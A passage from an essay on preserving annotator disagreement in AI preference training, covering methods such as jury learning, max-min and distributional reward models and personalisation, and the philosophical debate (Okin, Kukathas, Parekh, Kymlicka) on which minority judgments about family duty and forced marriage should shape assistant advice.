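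*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the best recent comparison, a competition in which fifteen teams built systems for four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. In the irony dataset, which has 18,778 short exchanges in nine languages, the best system's predicted share of "ironic" labels was off by about 21 percentage points on average. A baseline that predicted the same shares for every exchange was off by about 26 points, so the gain was modest.

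Soft labels are unreliable when few people judge each item. Suppose 59% of a large pool prefers A to B. Five annotators drawn at random will produce a soft label of 40% for A about a quarter of the time, and 80% about as often. Soft labels also don't show whether the same people chose B on one family question and on the next.

### Predicting what each annotator would say

In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran kept individual judgments by giving one language model a separate prediction head, a small output layer, for each annotator. The heads share the model's representation of the text, but each learns only from its own annotator's labels. On seven yes-or-no rating tasks, this method performed as well as or better than training on combined labels. The spread between the heads' predictions also better indicated where annotators disagreed. One limitation is that the model has no head for people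 who did not label its training data.

The competition included a task of this kind, in which systems predicted the label a particular annotator had given. The table compares the best system on each dataset with always guessing the most common label.

| Task | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Error of the best system | Error of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 37 | 16% of the scale | 24% of the scale |
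| Irony | 506 | 186 | 29% of labels | 32% of labels |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 500 | 8% of the scale | 36% of the scale |
| Inference | 4 | 483 | 12% of labels | 35% of labels |

The systems did best on the datasets where four people had judged nearly every item. Those four had also explained their labels in writing, and the three leading systems on these datasets used the explanations. This is a reason for developers to collect annotators' explanations, which preference datasets usually leave out.

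Only one team clearly beat the simple rule on irony. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made the task hard, but that can't be the whole explanation. The sarcasm dataset had more annotators with fewer labels each, and the best system there beat the rule by a wider margin.

The two highest-ranked teams gave a large language model examples of an annotator's past labels and asked it to predict the next one. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ten examples per annotator and then pooled the predictions into soft labels. All three top teams produced soft labels by pooling predictions for individual annotators, so modelling individuals seems to help predict how a group divides. In the winning system, most of the gain came from the examples and almost none from demographics, although another team's smaller model did benefit from data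 on annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data. The results therefore don't show that a system could predict a new person's judgments, as an assistant must do for most users.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer decide whose views count. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, for example by requiring that half its members have cared for an ageing parent. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would label a new item, and combines their verdicts. When practitioners composed juries to judge whether comments were toxic, their choices changed 14% of the verdicts.

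The make-up of the jury could easily decide which answer is preferred for the eldest child's question. In the earlier two-answer example, annotators who put the child's freedom first chose A over B with probability 0.8, and those who believed in family obligation did so with probability 0.1. A jury of 12 would favour A by 51% to 49% if five members believed in family obligation, but would favour B by 55% to 45% if six did.

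The method makes this choice visible, whereas in ordinary training it depends on who happened to be hired. But the jurors are a model's predictions, so if the model predicts carers' judgments badly, the jury will not represent carers' actual views. The 2025 competition suggests that such errors are common when a dataset has hundreds of annotators.

### Giving each answer a range of scores

A distributional reward model predicts an average score and a spread for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proposed this in 2023, trained one version with the formula:

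P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is an answer's average score, σ is its spread, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. A large spread brings the probability closer to one half, so the model can treat a pair as contested even when one answer has a higher average. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang and colleagues used general chat data and found that reward models with a spread were better than standard ones at recognising pairs on which annotators disagreed.

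A developer can then train the assistant to avoid answers that some people would find terrible, by basing the reward on a low point in each answer's range instead of the average. This would favour C if everyone found it acceptable.

The spread is hard to learn from comparisons alone. Doubling both the gap between the averages and the two spreads leaves the probability unchanged, so very different scores can fit the same labels. The output also doesn't show who disagrees. A and B could have identical spreads even if opposite groups reject them.

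### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains one assistant but uses a separate reward model for each group of annotators. The paper proves that a single reward model must fall short for a group by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinct.

Their method can find the groups without demographic data. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts that person's labels. It then retrains each model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. The assistant's training objective is:

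maximise over π: the smallest value, across groups u, of (average r_u under π) − λ × (distance from the starting model)

Here π is the assistant's pattern of answers, r_u is group u's reward and λ is the penalty weight. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the assistant in that group's favour.

When simulated majority annotators outnumbered minority annotators two to one, close to the 70/30 case, a single reward model correctly predicted 73% of the majority's choices but only 49% of the minority's, where guessing would get 50%. At ten to one, its accuracy on the minority's choices fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

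Max-min training improved the minority's results. In one pair of groups, the resulting assistant's answers beat the starting model's 60% of the time by the minority's standard, compared with 44% for an assistant trained on the two-to-one data. The majority's figure hardly changed. GPT-4 played the annotators and judged the answers, on only 50 prompts, so these results are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

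Max-min training needs enough minority labels to train a separate reward model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment on film reviews in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Max-min training approached equal treatment only when the minority made up about 20% of annotators. Below that, the minority, which the method is meant to protect, did worse as its share shrank.

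In their alternative, all groups share one layer that learns common traits, and each group learns its own weights for combining them, so everyone's labels help train the shared layer. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this improved the win rate by up to 20% over max-min training with separate models. The method is likely to be weaker on traits that only the minority cares about. If the majority's labels never depend on whether an answer mentions duty to parents, they can't help the shared layer learn to recognise such mentions.

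### Learning the preferences of one user

A personalised model gives different people different answers. Some methods represent a user's preferences as a latent variable, a set of numbers that the system infers from a few of that person's choices. In 2024, Poddar and colleagues trained a reward model that takes these numbers as an extra input, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. In 2025, Sorensen and colleagues tested value profiles, which serve a similar purpose but are written in ordinary prose, so a user could read and correct them.

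Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, train a model on both sides of a value conflict at once. Their dataset has 4,652 dilemmas about risk, competition, patience and whether to rely on intuition or analysis. Each scenario appears with two opposing preferences, for instance "risk-taking" with the bold option as the correct choice and "risk-averse" with the cautious one. The training error adds the two together:

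loss = λ₊ × (error on the choice for preference p₊) + λ₋ × (error on the choice for preference p₋)

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much each side counts, and equal weights worked best when the model had to select every suitable option.

Training on only one set of preferences made models worse at matching the opposing set. A small Qwen model trained this way matched the preferences it was trained on 85% of the time and the opposing ones 35% of the time. After paired fine-tuning, it matched the two sets 88% and 82% of the time.

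Much of the gain comes from training on data that includes both sides. With a Llama model, ordinary fine-tuning on the paired data reached an average of 86.6%, and the new method reached 88.9%. On a second dataset, both methods reached 96.67%, which the abstract presents as the new method's best result. The abstract also reports a 44.76% improvement in matching individual users, but in the results that figure is the accuracy on questions with several correct options, not an improvement.

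None of the dilemmas' dimensions concerns family duty, and GPT-4o judged the written answers. A developer could write pairs about the eldest child, with B as the correct answer for someone who believes in family obligation and A for someone who doesn't. Such pairs would have no obvious place for C, or for a user who feels drawn to both A and B.

### What three methods would do with the eldest child's question

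In the earlier three-answer example, 70% of annotators rank the answers A, C, B and 30% rank them B, C, A. Both groups assign utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 to their first, second and third choices. A model trained in the ordinary way gives A more than 99% of the time.

Soft labels alone change nothing if the developer uses them to train an ordinary reward model. Fitting one score per answer to the 70/30 soft label on each pair gives the same scores as fitting the individual labels, so the assistant still recommends taking the job almost every time. To use the distribution, the developer also has to change how the assistant picks answers. If it picks them in proportion to how many annotators rank them first, it gives A 70% of the time, B 30% and C never, even though C would suit everyone fairly well.

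A max-min objective selects C because always giving C yields 0.8 for both groups, while mixing A and B equally yields only 0.5 for each. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the assistant would give C about 91% of the time and A and B about 4.5% each.

This result depends on C's exact utility, which the labels don't show. If C were worth only 0.4 to everyone, the max-min objective without the penalty would alternate between A and B. The result also depends on the zero point of each group's scores. If the developer adds 1 to all the minority's scores, the predicted labels stay the same because they depend only on differences between scores, but the majority now always has the lower score, so the assistant gives A. A developer therefore has to decide how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's before max-min training can protect either group.

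A personalised model chooses a response based on the probability p that the user shares the minority's ranking. The expected utility is 1 − p for A, p for B and 0.8 for C, so the model should give A when p is below 0.2, B when it is above 0.8, and C in between. With no information about the user, p is 0.3 and the model should give C.

Suppose the model then observes the user's choices on similar family questions, where the majority takes the family's side 20% of the time and the minority 90%. One choice for the family raises p from 0.3 to 0.66, but the answer is still C. A second raises it to 0.90, and the answer becomes B. If the first choice is for independence instead, p falls from 0.3 to 0.05 and the answer becomes A.

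The table leaves out the penalty, except in the first row.

| Method | Answers given | Utility to the 70% | Utility to the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels with an ordinary reward model | A over 99% of the time | About 1 | About 0 | About 0.7 |
| Soft labels, answers in proportion | A 70%, B 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Max-min objective | C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Personalised, nothing known about the user | C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
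| Personalised, user's ranking known | A or B, whichever the user favours | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row looks ideal only because utility here means that users get the answer they already favour. A user who believes in staying may need to hear that the siblings could share the care, and an assistant that always agrees will not mention it.

### Judgments from people in the culture concerned

Some researchers preserve cultural differences by training models on labels from each culture. In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers judged 31,700 responses to 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. The questions cover customs, social norms, opinions, language and everyday knowledge. The main group of two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators scored responses from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted local expectations. The researchers paired the highest- and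 lowest-scored responses and used these pairs for direct preference optimisation.

In most comparisons, this small dataset helped more than general preference data, including some sets several times its size. On 150 test questions about Chinese culture, a Llama model's average score rose from 3.78 to 4.88 out of 10, and a stronger Qwen model's rose from 7.28 to 7.61. A Mistral model barely improved, from 3.53 to 3.61 in Chinese and from 2.34 to 2.35 in Japanese. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before preference labels can help.

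GPT-4o produced these scores by comparing each answer with a human-written reference. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators, so they are probably a good measure of whether an answer is culturally informed.

CARE is less informative about contested family norms because the researchers deliberately left out highly controversial topics, which is partly why their annotators agreed closely. The reference answer to a question about whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many don't. A similar answer would be a reasonable way to describe views on whether the eldest child should stay. But the training pairs come from very few people, so if both Chinese annotators thought the eldest child should stay, a model could learn that this is the Chinese answer.

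Emotional support is closer to family advice. For *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter*, Liu, Arnaout and colleagues (2025) collected 462 Reddit posts by people in distress from Arabic, Chinese, German and Jewish backgrounds. Strict parents were a common theme in the Arabic and Chinese posts. The researchers changed the instructions given to three small models without retraining them. In one version, they told the model to play someone from the user's culture. In another, they gave it guidelines from cross-cultural counselling. In a third, they added notes by people from that culture marking the culturally important parts of the post. A fourth version combined all three.

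Role-play alone raised Aya's average score for cultural awareness only slightly, from 3.37 to 3.51 out of 5, while the combined version reached 4.16. With Llama, role-play alone beat both the guidelines and the notes, but the combined version scored higher still.

A language model gave those scores, and people checked the results. Two people from each culture compared the versions. In all 12 combinations of model and culture, they favoured a version that included the notes for cultural awareness. Two psychologists also reviewed 200 responses and agreed that the models' responses avoided adding to the user's distress 80% of the time, compared with 28% for replies from Reddit users.

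This is better evidence than a model's scores alone, although two people can't represent a culture. A real assistant would also have no annotator's notes to mark which of the user's words matter, so it would have to work out for itself whether "my parents say they will manage" is a reassurance or a request.

### Models as stand-ins for annotators

Developers could save much of the cost of recruiting annotators if models could imitate them. How well models do this depends on the information they have. In the 2025 competition, models predicted annotators' labels better when given examples of those people's own labels. Models asked to represent a whole cultural quadrant did poorly on safety ratings.

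Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained a separate model to represent each of eight countries, including China, Iraq, Thailand and the United States. For training data, they converted World Values Survey answers into about 150,000 questions and written replies. If 30% of a country's respondents chose an option, about 30% of that country's replies to the question expressed it.

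Pairs of these models negotiated over 457 contested topics. Each model started with statements of its core values and could add new statements that stayed close to its own position, appealed to the other side and avoided repetition. They stopped when neither could improve its result by adding another statement. Between the American and Thai models, ordinary debate drifted towards the American position, while negotiation ended closer to the middle.

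The researchers measured acceptance by how predictable one model's text was to the other, and no one from the eight countries judged whether the compromises were acceptable. As printed, the formula divides the final gap between the models by the initial gap, so a high score would mean the models had stayed far apart, yet the paper treats high scores as good. Each country also represented a whole cultural cluster. Iraq, for example, stood for its neighbours.

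Such models could still help with drafting. A negotiation between two of them might produce a version of C that no developer had thought of, and annotators could then judge it. Using the models' approval as a preference label would be much riskier, because an error in how a model represents Thai families would enter the data as a Thai judgment.

### What these methods cost

To preserve individual judgments, a dataset needs an identifier that links each person's labels. Ten labels on family conflicts can reveal a good deal about someone's relationship with their parents, especially alongside their age and nationality. All four competition datasets include annotators' age and gender, and some add nationality, education or ethnicity. When a dataset has four annotators, these details come close to identifying each of them. Developers can publish predictions for groups instead of individuals,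 but this loses some of the individual differences that the identifiers preserved.

Most annotators also label too few prompts about families for us to tell whether their choices reflect deference or honour. Someone who judges 200 general prompts may see only two or three about families. Asking every annotator the same few questions about family norms would cost less than collecting hundreds of labels from each person.

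Using country to predict a user's preferences when labels are scarce can disregard minorities within that country. Suppose 85% of people in a country rank the answers B, C, A and the rest rank them A, C, B. Everyone gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.8 from their second and 0 from their last. A model that uses only country to maximize expected utility will give everyone B, because B's expected utility is 0.85 and C's is 0.8. Choosing B over C raises the average by 0.05, but the other 15% get 0 instead of 0.8.

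### Three ways to answer one user

An assistant that has learned how people disagree still has to decide how to answer the eldest child. It could present several views, ask about the child's values, or silently adapt its answer to what it has inferred about the child. No study seems to have compared all three on family conflicts.

A model that presents several views might set out A, B and C and explain what would make each a good choice. It doesn't have to guess about the child, and its answer could help someone who hasn't decided. But the answer is longer, and many people who ask for advice want a recommendation. The developer must still choose which views to include. Presenting three views as equals could also suggest that people are evenly divided when they are not.

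Asking the user takes one more message, but in the worked example, learning their ranking raises the expected utility from 0.8 to 1 if they have a settled view and report it accurately. The question should be about the specific case, because people's answers about abstract values barely predict their concrete choices. "Would you feel you had failed your parents if you left?" is more useful than "How important is family to you?", but the first wording could also create the guilt it is meant to detect. It would be more neutral to ask what the user thinks they owe their parents and what their siblings have agreed to do.

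Silent adaptation is the quickest option for the user and the hardest to correct. In the example, after a user makes two choices in the family's favour, the model gives B, which is wrong for about one such user in ten. That user sees confident advice to stay and cannot tell that it is based on earlier conversations. The inference may also be out of date, since someone who sided with the family over a wedding last year may feel differently about a career.

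For a decision as serious as the eldest child's, the model should probably ask a few brief questions, then recommend an answer and give the strongest reason against it. If the child doesn't want to answer questions, offering several views is safer than acting on an unstated guess. Adapting to the user without saying so is easier to defend for tone and length, where a mistake does the user little harm.

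## Which minority judgments should count

A training method that preserves minority judgments also preserves harmful ones. It can keep the view that a daughter must marry the man her father has chosen as easily as the view that an eldest child should stay with ageing parents. Developers therefore need a way to decide which judgments should shape an assistant's advice.

No study seems to have used annotators' labels about families to test rules for which minority judgments should count. The most relevant arguments come from political philosophers, who have disagreed since the 1990s about how far a liberal society should tolerate minority customs that restrict women and young people. Much of their debate is about marriage and home life, but it concerns what governments should do rather than what an AI assistant should advise.

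### Four family demands

Four made-up users show how much can change while the word "duty" stays the same.

- The nurse: a 27-year-old lives with her parents because she believes she owes them her company and part of her wages. She asks how to stop quarrelling with her father, who wants to know when she will be home each night.
- The introduction: a man's parents want him to meet a friend's daughter with a view to marriage. He would rather find someone himself, but he asks how to prepare for the meeting.
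- The hidden illness: a man has epilepsy, and his parents say that nobody will marry his sisters if people find out. He asks how to keep it from everyone, including his fiancée.
- The forced marriage: an 18-year-old's family has taken her passport and told her that her brother will hurt her if she refuses to marry a cousin. She asks whether to go through with it.

An annotator could prefer the answer that goes along with the family every time.

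| Case | Consent | Way out | Risk | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | She chose this and would choose it again | She could rent a room and hurt her parents' feelings | Low | Mostly the nurse, who also gets company and help |
| Introduction | He agrees to meet, not to marry | Easy now, harder after each further step | Low at first | The man, and the woman if he misleads her |
| Hidden illness | He agrees, partly out of fear for his sisters, but his fiancée has no say | He can tell people later, but she may already have married him | A seizure when nobody knows how to help | The man and his fiancée |
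| Forced marriage | None, because she faces a threat | Her family is blocking it | Violence and rape | Almost entirely the 18-year-old |

One added fact can make either the introduction or the hidden illness much more serious. Suppose the man likes the woman less after every meeting, but his parents have already announced an engagement and paid for a hall. He can still refuse, but doing so would now humiliate two families. An annotator who thought he should attend the first meeting has expressed no view on whether he should refuse at this point.

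If a man hides an illness, it matters whom he hides it from. If he doesn't tell the neighbours, he is only keeping his medical history private. If he avoids doctors, he goes without treatment. If he drives a van for a living and hides his seizures from his employer, he endangers strangers. A label favouring "keep it in the family" could refer to any of these cases, so the prompt has to specify who doesn't know.

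### Individual rights as a limit

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made the best-known case for letting individual rights limit respect for culture. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), she answered liberals who often defend minority cultures on the ground that a secure culture gives its members self-respect and a range of lives to choose from. Okin argued that a person's place within the culture matters at least as much. A girl whose family teaches her to defer to men and chooses her husband for her gains little self-respect or choice from the culture's survival. Protecting the culture may also give more power to the people who restrict her.

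Okin adds that families do much of this at home, where outsiders can't see it. In 1996 a father who had recently moved from Iraq to the American Midwest asked the police to find his missing daughter. He had arranged for her and her sister, aged 13 and 14, to marry two of his friends, and was astonished when the police arrested him. If he hadn't called them, the authorities would probably never have learned of the marriages. For a developer, then, a lack of complaints from a community is weak evidence that its young women accept its customs.

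General statements of human rights may not help much either. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was one of the sources for Anthropic's first constitution, but Okin pointed out in a 2001 talk, *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, that it is about protection from governments. Many women instead face violence from husbands, boyfriends or fathers.

Article 37 of the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2011, requires the countries that have joined to make it a crime to force anyone to marry, or to lure someone abroad for that purpose. Article 42 rules out culture, custom, religion, tradition and "so-called honour" as justifications for the violence that the treaty covers, including claims that the victim broke a norm of proper behaviour.

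Even philosophers who want more room for minority customs oppose forced marriage. Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, would leave illiberal communities largely alone, but thinks British courts were right to annul marriages that people had entered under duress. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, calls forced marriage evil on any conceivable moral ground. Kymlicka writes in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* that most liberal defenders of minority rights accept that a state may insist that immigrants follow liberal norms in such cases.

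This agreement gives developers a good reason not to train an assistant to recommend submission, even if the annotators who favour it are sincere. The agreement doesn't settle the other three cases, where nobody has made a threat.

### What a culture can settle for itself

Parekh would insist only on basic rights. Beyond those, he argues, inequality between men and women is hard to measure or even define, and outsiders who assume that a contented woman must be indoctrinated deny her the equality they claim to defend. He cites Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear a headscarf to school, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show boys how they wished to be treated. They used the tradition both to preserve it and to change it. The nurse might be doing something similar if she texts her father each evening so that he stops objecting to her late shifts.

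Kukathas describes a harder case, a bride who doesn't want the match but marries because she is convinced it is her duty. In one way she is worse off than a coerced bride who can run away, because her choice looks genuine. Kukathas doubts that a state could help her without overriding her convictions. He thinks people's acceptance of a custom gives it only minimal legitimacy. Their acceptance is a reason to be careful about using power against the custom, but it doesn't show that the custom is good.

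Kukathas worries mainly that people who dominate a small community are also well placed to capture any larger authority set up to correct them. An assistant can't annul a marriage or punish a father, so his argument doesn't rule out telling the bride that she may refuse. But one company's assistant may advise millions of families, which makes it more like the central authority he distrusts than like an outspoken aunt.

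The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises how Kymlicka tries to reconcile the two sides by separating two kinds of group right. He defends external protections, which shield a minority from the power of the wider society, but rejects internal restrictions, which let a minority limit its own members.

A developer who gives extra weight to Nigerian annotators in preference training, so that Americans can't outvote them, provides something like what Kymlicka calls an external protection. If the assistant then tells a Nigerian daughter that she has no right to refuse a match, the same labels act as an internal restriction. Feminist critics have made a similar objection to Kymlicka about self-government, because a community that controls its own membership can use that power to exclude women. A developer therefore has to check how the labels affect the person asking, as well as whose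 labels they are.

### Fair procedures and the user's own values

If people will keep disagreeing about such cases, a developer could look for a fair way to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel takes this approach to AI in general, arguing that the task is to find principles people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, not to identify the true morality.

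One way to find such principles is to ask what people would accept if they didn't know who they would be. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, mentions a version in which they don't know whether they will be born into a majority or a minority. For family advice, they should also not know whether they will be the father or the daughter. Few people would then accept a rule that let families threaten an 18-year-old. The method is much less decisive about the nurse, because someone who might be either her or a lonely parent could reasonably accept several customs.

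Another option is actual deliberation, which would suit Coyne's authority model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals that give special weight to the women at the centre of a dispute. But people may reject a decision if they distrust whoever makes it. Kymlicka notes that many American Indian leaders affirm human rights but don't want the US Supreme Court to review their tribes' decisions, because the Court legitimised the conquest of their land. Likewise, a community could agree that forced marriage is wrong but object to a foreign AI company deciding which community members' labels to discard.

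A developer could instead defer to the user's own considered values. Users live with the results of the advice, and they know things about their families that no annotator does. The nurse would get help living with her father, while a colleague who felt suffocated in the same position would get help moving out.

However, the user isn't always the one who suffers the consequences. A father might ask how to make his daughter agree to a marriage, and the man with epilepsy can't consent on behalf of his fiancée. A user under threat may write what her relatives expect, particularly if they read her messages. Okin also argues that people may accept their position because they have learned from birth to see themselves as inferior. Kukathas replies that dismissing their preferences as conditioning takes away their voice too. An assistant can avoid much of this dispute by believing the user about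 what she values and asking about facts that don't depend on her values, such as who has her passport.

### Who speaks for a culture

A developer who wants to learn what people in a culture think has to choose whom to ask. If the developer looks for cultural experts, they may well find community leaders, teachers and translators, who are likely to be older, urban and educated, and in many places male. The person asking for advice may be a young woman whom these experts expect to give way in a family conflict.

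Philosophers call people in her position "minorities within minorities", a term that also covers religious dissenters, gay people and children. To present a united front, a community's leaders may exaggerate how much its members agree. As Kymlicka points out, leaders who reject human rights as foreign may be protecting their own authority to interpret the community's traditions. Members who demand rights often want a say in that interpretation. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a dissenting annotator as less authentic than an elder.

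Recruiting older women wouldn't solve the problem. Okin gives three reasons why they may defend customs that restrict the young. Older women can find it hard to question rules that have shaped their whole lives, they can come to need to impose those rules on others because they lived under them, and their standing depends partly on having raised their children and grandchildren to follow them. Parekh observes that in some societies women have low status when young and great authority as grandmothers, and he takes this as a reason not to call such societies simply sexist. This change in status also means that a grandmother and her granddaughter can have opposite interests in the same rule.

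Suppose a developer asks 100 people from one community whether a reluctant daughter should accept a match. Eighty are parents, and 75% of them say yes. The other 20 are unmarried young women, and 20% of them say yes. The developer would record 64% support, although 80% of the young women, who might have to marry, are opposed. Weighting the two groups equally would reduce support to 47.5%. Max-min training would protect the young women only if it treated them as a separate group.

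General pools of annotators can have the opposite bias. Community Alignment's, for example, included few people of the ageing parents' generation.

Privacy also matters, because a young woman who depends on the relatives sitting next to her may choose the answer they would like. Okin cites the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that how easily people can leave a situation affects how much say they have in it. Participants in *Whose Norms?* agreed least about their own country's customs, so a developer that gets unanimous labels from one community should check how it recruited the annotators and who could see their answers.

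### Mistaking duty for abuse

Annotators can also see coercion where there is none. Someone who escaped a controlling home at 18 might read the nurse's question, notice that the father tracks his daughter and takes her wages, and prefer the answer that tells her to leave.

In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, another reply to Okin, Bhabha warns against picturing minorities as people who merely preserve the orthodoxies of their cultures of origin, and observes that patriarchal elders hold a strangely similar view. Neither view accounts for a nurse who has thought about what she owes her parents and decided to stay.

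Such mistakes can leave the user worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cécile Laborde's argument that banning headscarves in French schools encouraged parents to move their daughters to religious schools, where they would encounter fewer points of view. A user whose assistant insults her parents might likewise stop asking it about them, even when she needs help.

Kukathas gives a far more extreme example. For decades, Australian officials took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes, mostly believing that this served the children's interests. The removals traumatised both children and parents. An assistant can't remove anyone from home, but the example shows how confidently well-meaning outsiders can misjudge a family.

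The right amount of caution depends partly on how common coercion is. Suppose 1% of users who mention an arranged introduction are being coerced, and an assistant trained on wary annotators' labels warns 90% of those users and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 users, it would warn 90 who need the warning and 990 who don't. That many unneeded warnings would be acceptable if each were a question such as "What would happen if you said no?", but not if each advised the user to cut off their parents.

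The same question would help with the nurse. If her father would sulk, this is an ordinary family quarrel, but if he would lock her in, she needs different advice regardless of her culture.

### Four tests for a minority judgment

A developer could count a minority judgment only if it is stable on reflection, backed by reasons, shared by the people it affects, or compatible with their safety and their freedom to leave. The table applies each test to the judgment that the user should go along with the family.

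| Test | Nurse | Introduction | Hidden illness | Forced marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable on reflection | Passes, unless the annotator has honest doubts | Passes, unless the annotator has honest doubts | Passes if the fear of gossip lasts | Wrongly passes if the annotator is a firm believer |
| Backed by reasons | Passes, but favours articulate annotators | Passes, but favours articulate annotators | Passes, with good reasons on both sides | Wrongly passes if the annotator can argue for honour |
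| Shared by those affected | Passes if she and her parents agree | Passes if the man and the woman are both willing | Gives no result, because the fiancée doesn't know | Wrongly passes if the bride agrees out of fear |
| Safe, with a way out | Passes, unless leaving has to be painless | Passes until refusing becomes too costly | Depends on who doesn't know | Correctly fails, but leaves open what advice is safe |

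Consistency checks would accept the judgments of a grandfather who has defended forced marriage for 50 years and reject those of someone who is torn about leaving their parents. Requiring reasons has a similar weakness, since it favors annotators with more education and practice in argument. Reasons are more useful for finding out what a label means than for deciding whether it should count.

Asking the people affected is better, because it includes those who are harmed. But it can't protect the fiancée, because nobody can consult her without revealing the secret. It also can't help Kukathas's dutiful bride, who would say that she agrees.

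The test of safety and exit depends on what counts as being able to leave. Kymlicka compares three answers. Kukathas requires only a legal right to go, which the nurse has. The philosopher Joseph Raz also requires that people know what other lives are open to them and have the skills to manage one, and a qualified nurse probably meets that requirement. Okin wants the state to remove the sexist customs and stereotypes that make leaving difficult. By that standard, the nurse may not be free to leave if her upbringing has taught her that a good daughter stays.

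Raz's version seems the most useful for judging labels. Kukathas's would count an adult as free to leave even if she couldn't read or speak the local language. Okin's, applied strictly to advice, could rule out many ordinary family duties, because people learn most of their duties at home.

A workable rule would be to apply the test of safety and exit first, then consider the views of the people who bear the burden, and use the stability of the judgments and the annotators' reasons to interpret the labels. Judgments that the nurse should stay would count fully. Judgments in favour of the introduction would count for the meeting, but not for a wedding the man no longer wants. Secrecy judgments would count only for keeping the matter from the neighbours, not from the doctor, the employer or the fiancée. A label in favour of submitting to the forced marriage could stay in the dataset as a record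 of what an annotator thinks, but the developer shouldn't train the assistant on it.

Before excluding such a label, the developer should read the annotator's reason. Suppose one answer tells the 18-year-old to announce tonight that she refuses, and another to appear to agree while she contacts a helpline from a phone her family can't check. An annotator who prefers the second answer may know that refusing openly can be dangerous for girls in her position. A filter that removed every label favouring apparent obedience would discard that knowledge and train the assistant to give the more dangerous advice.
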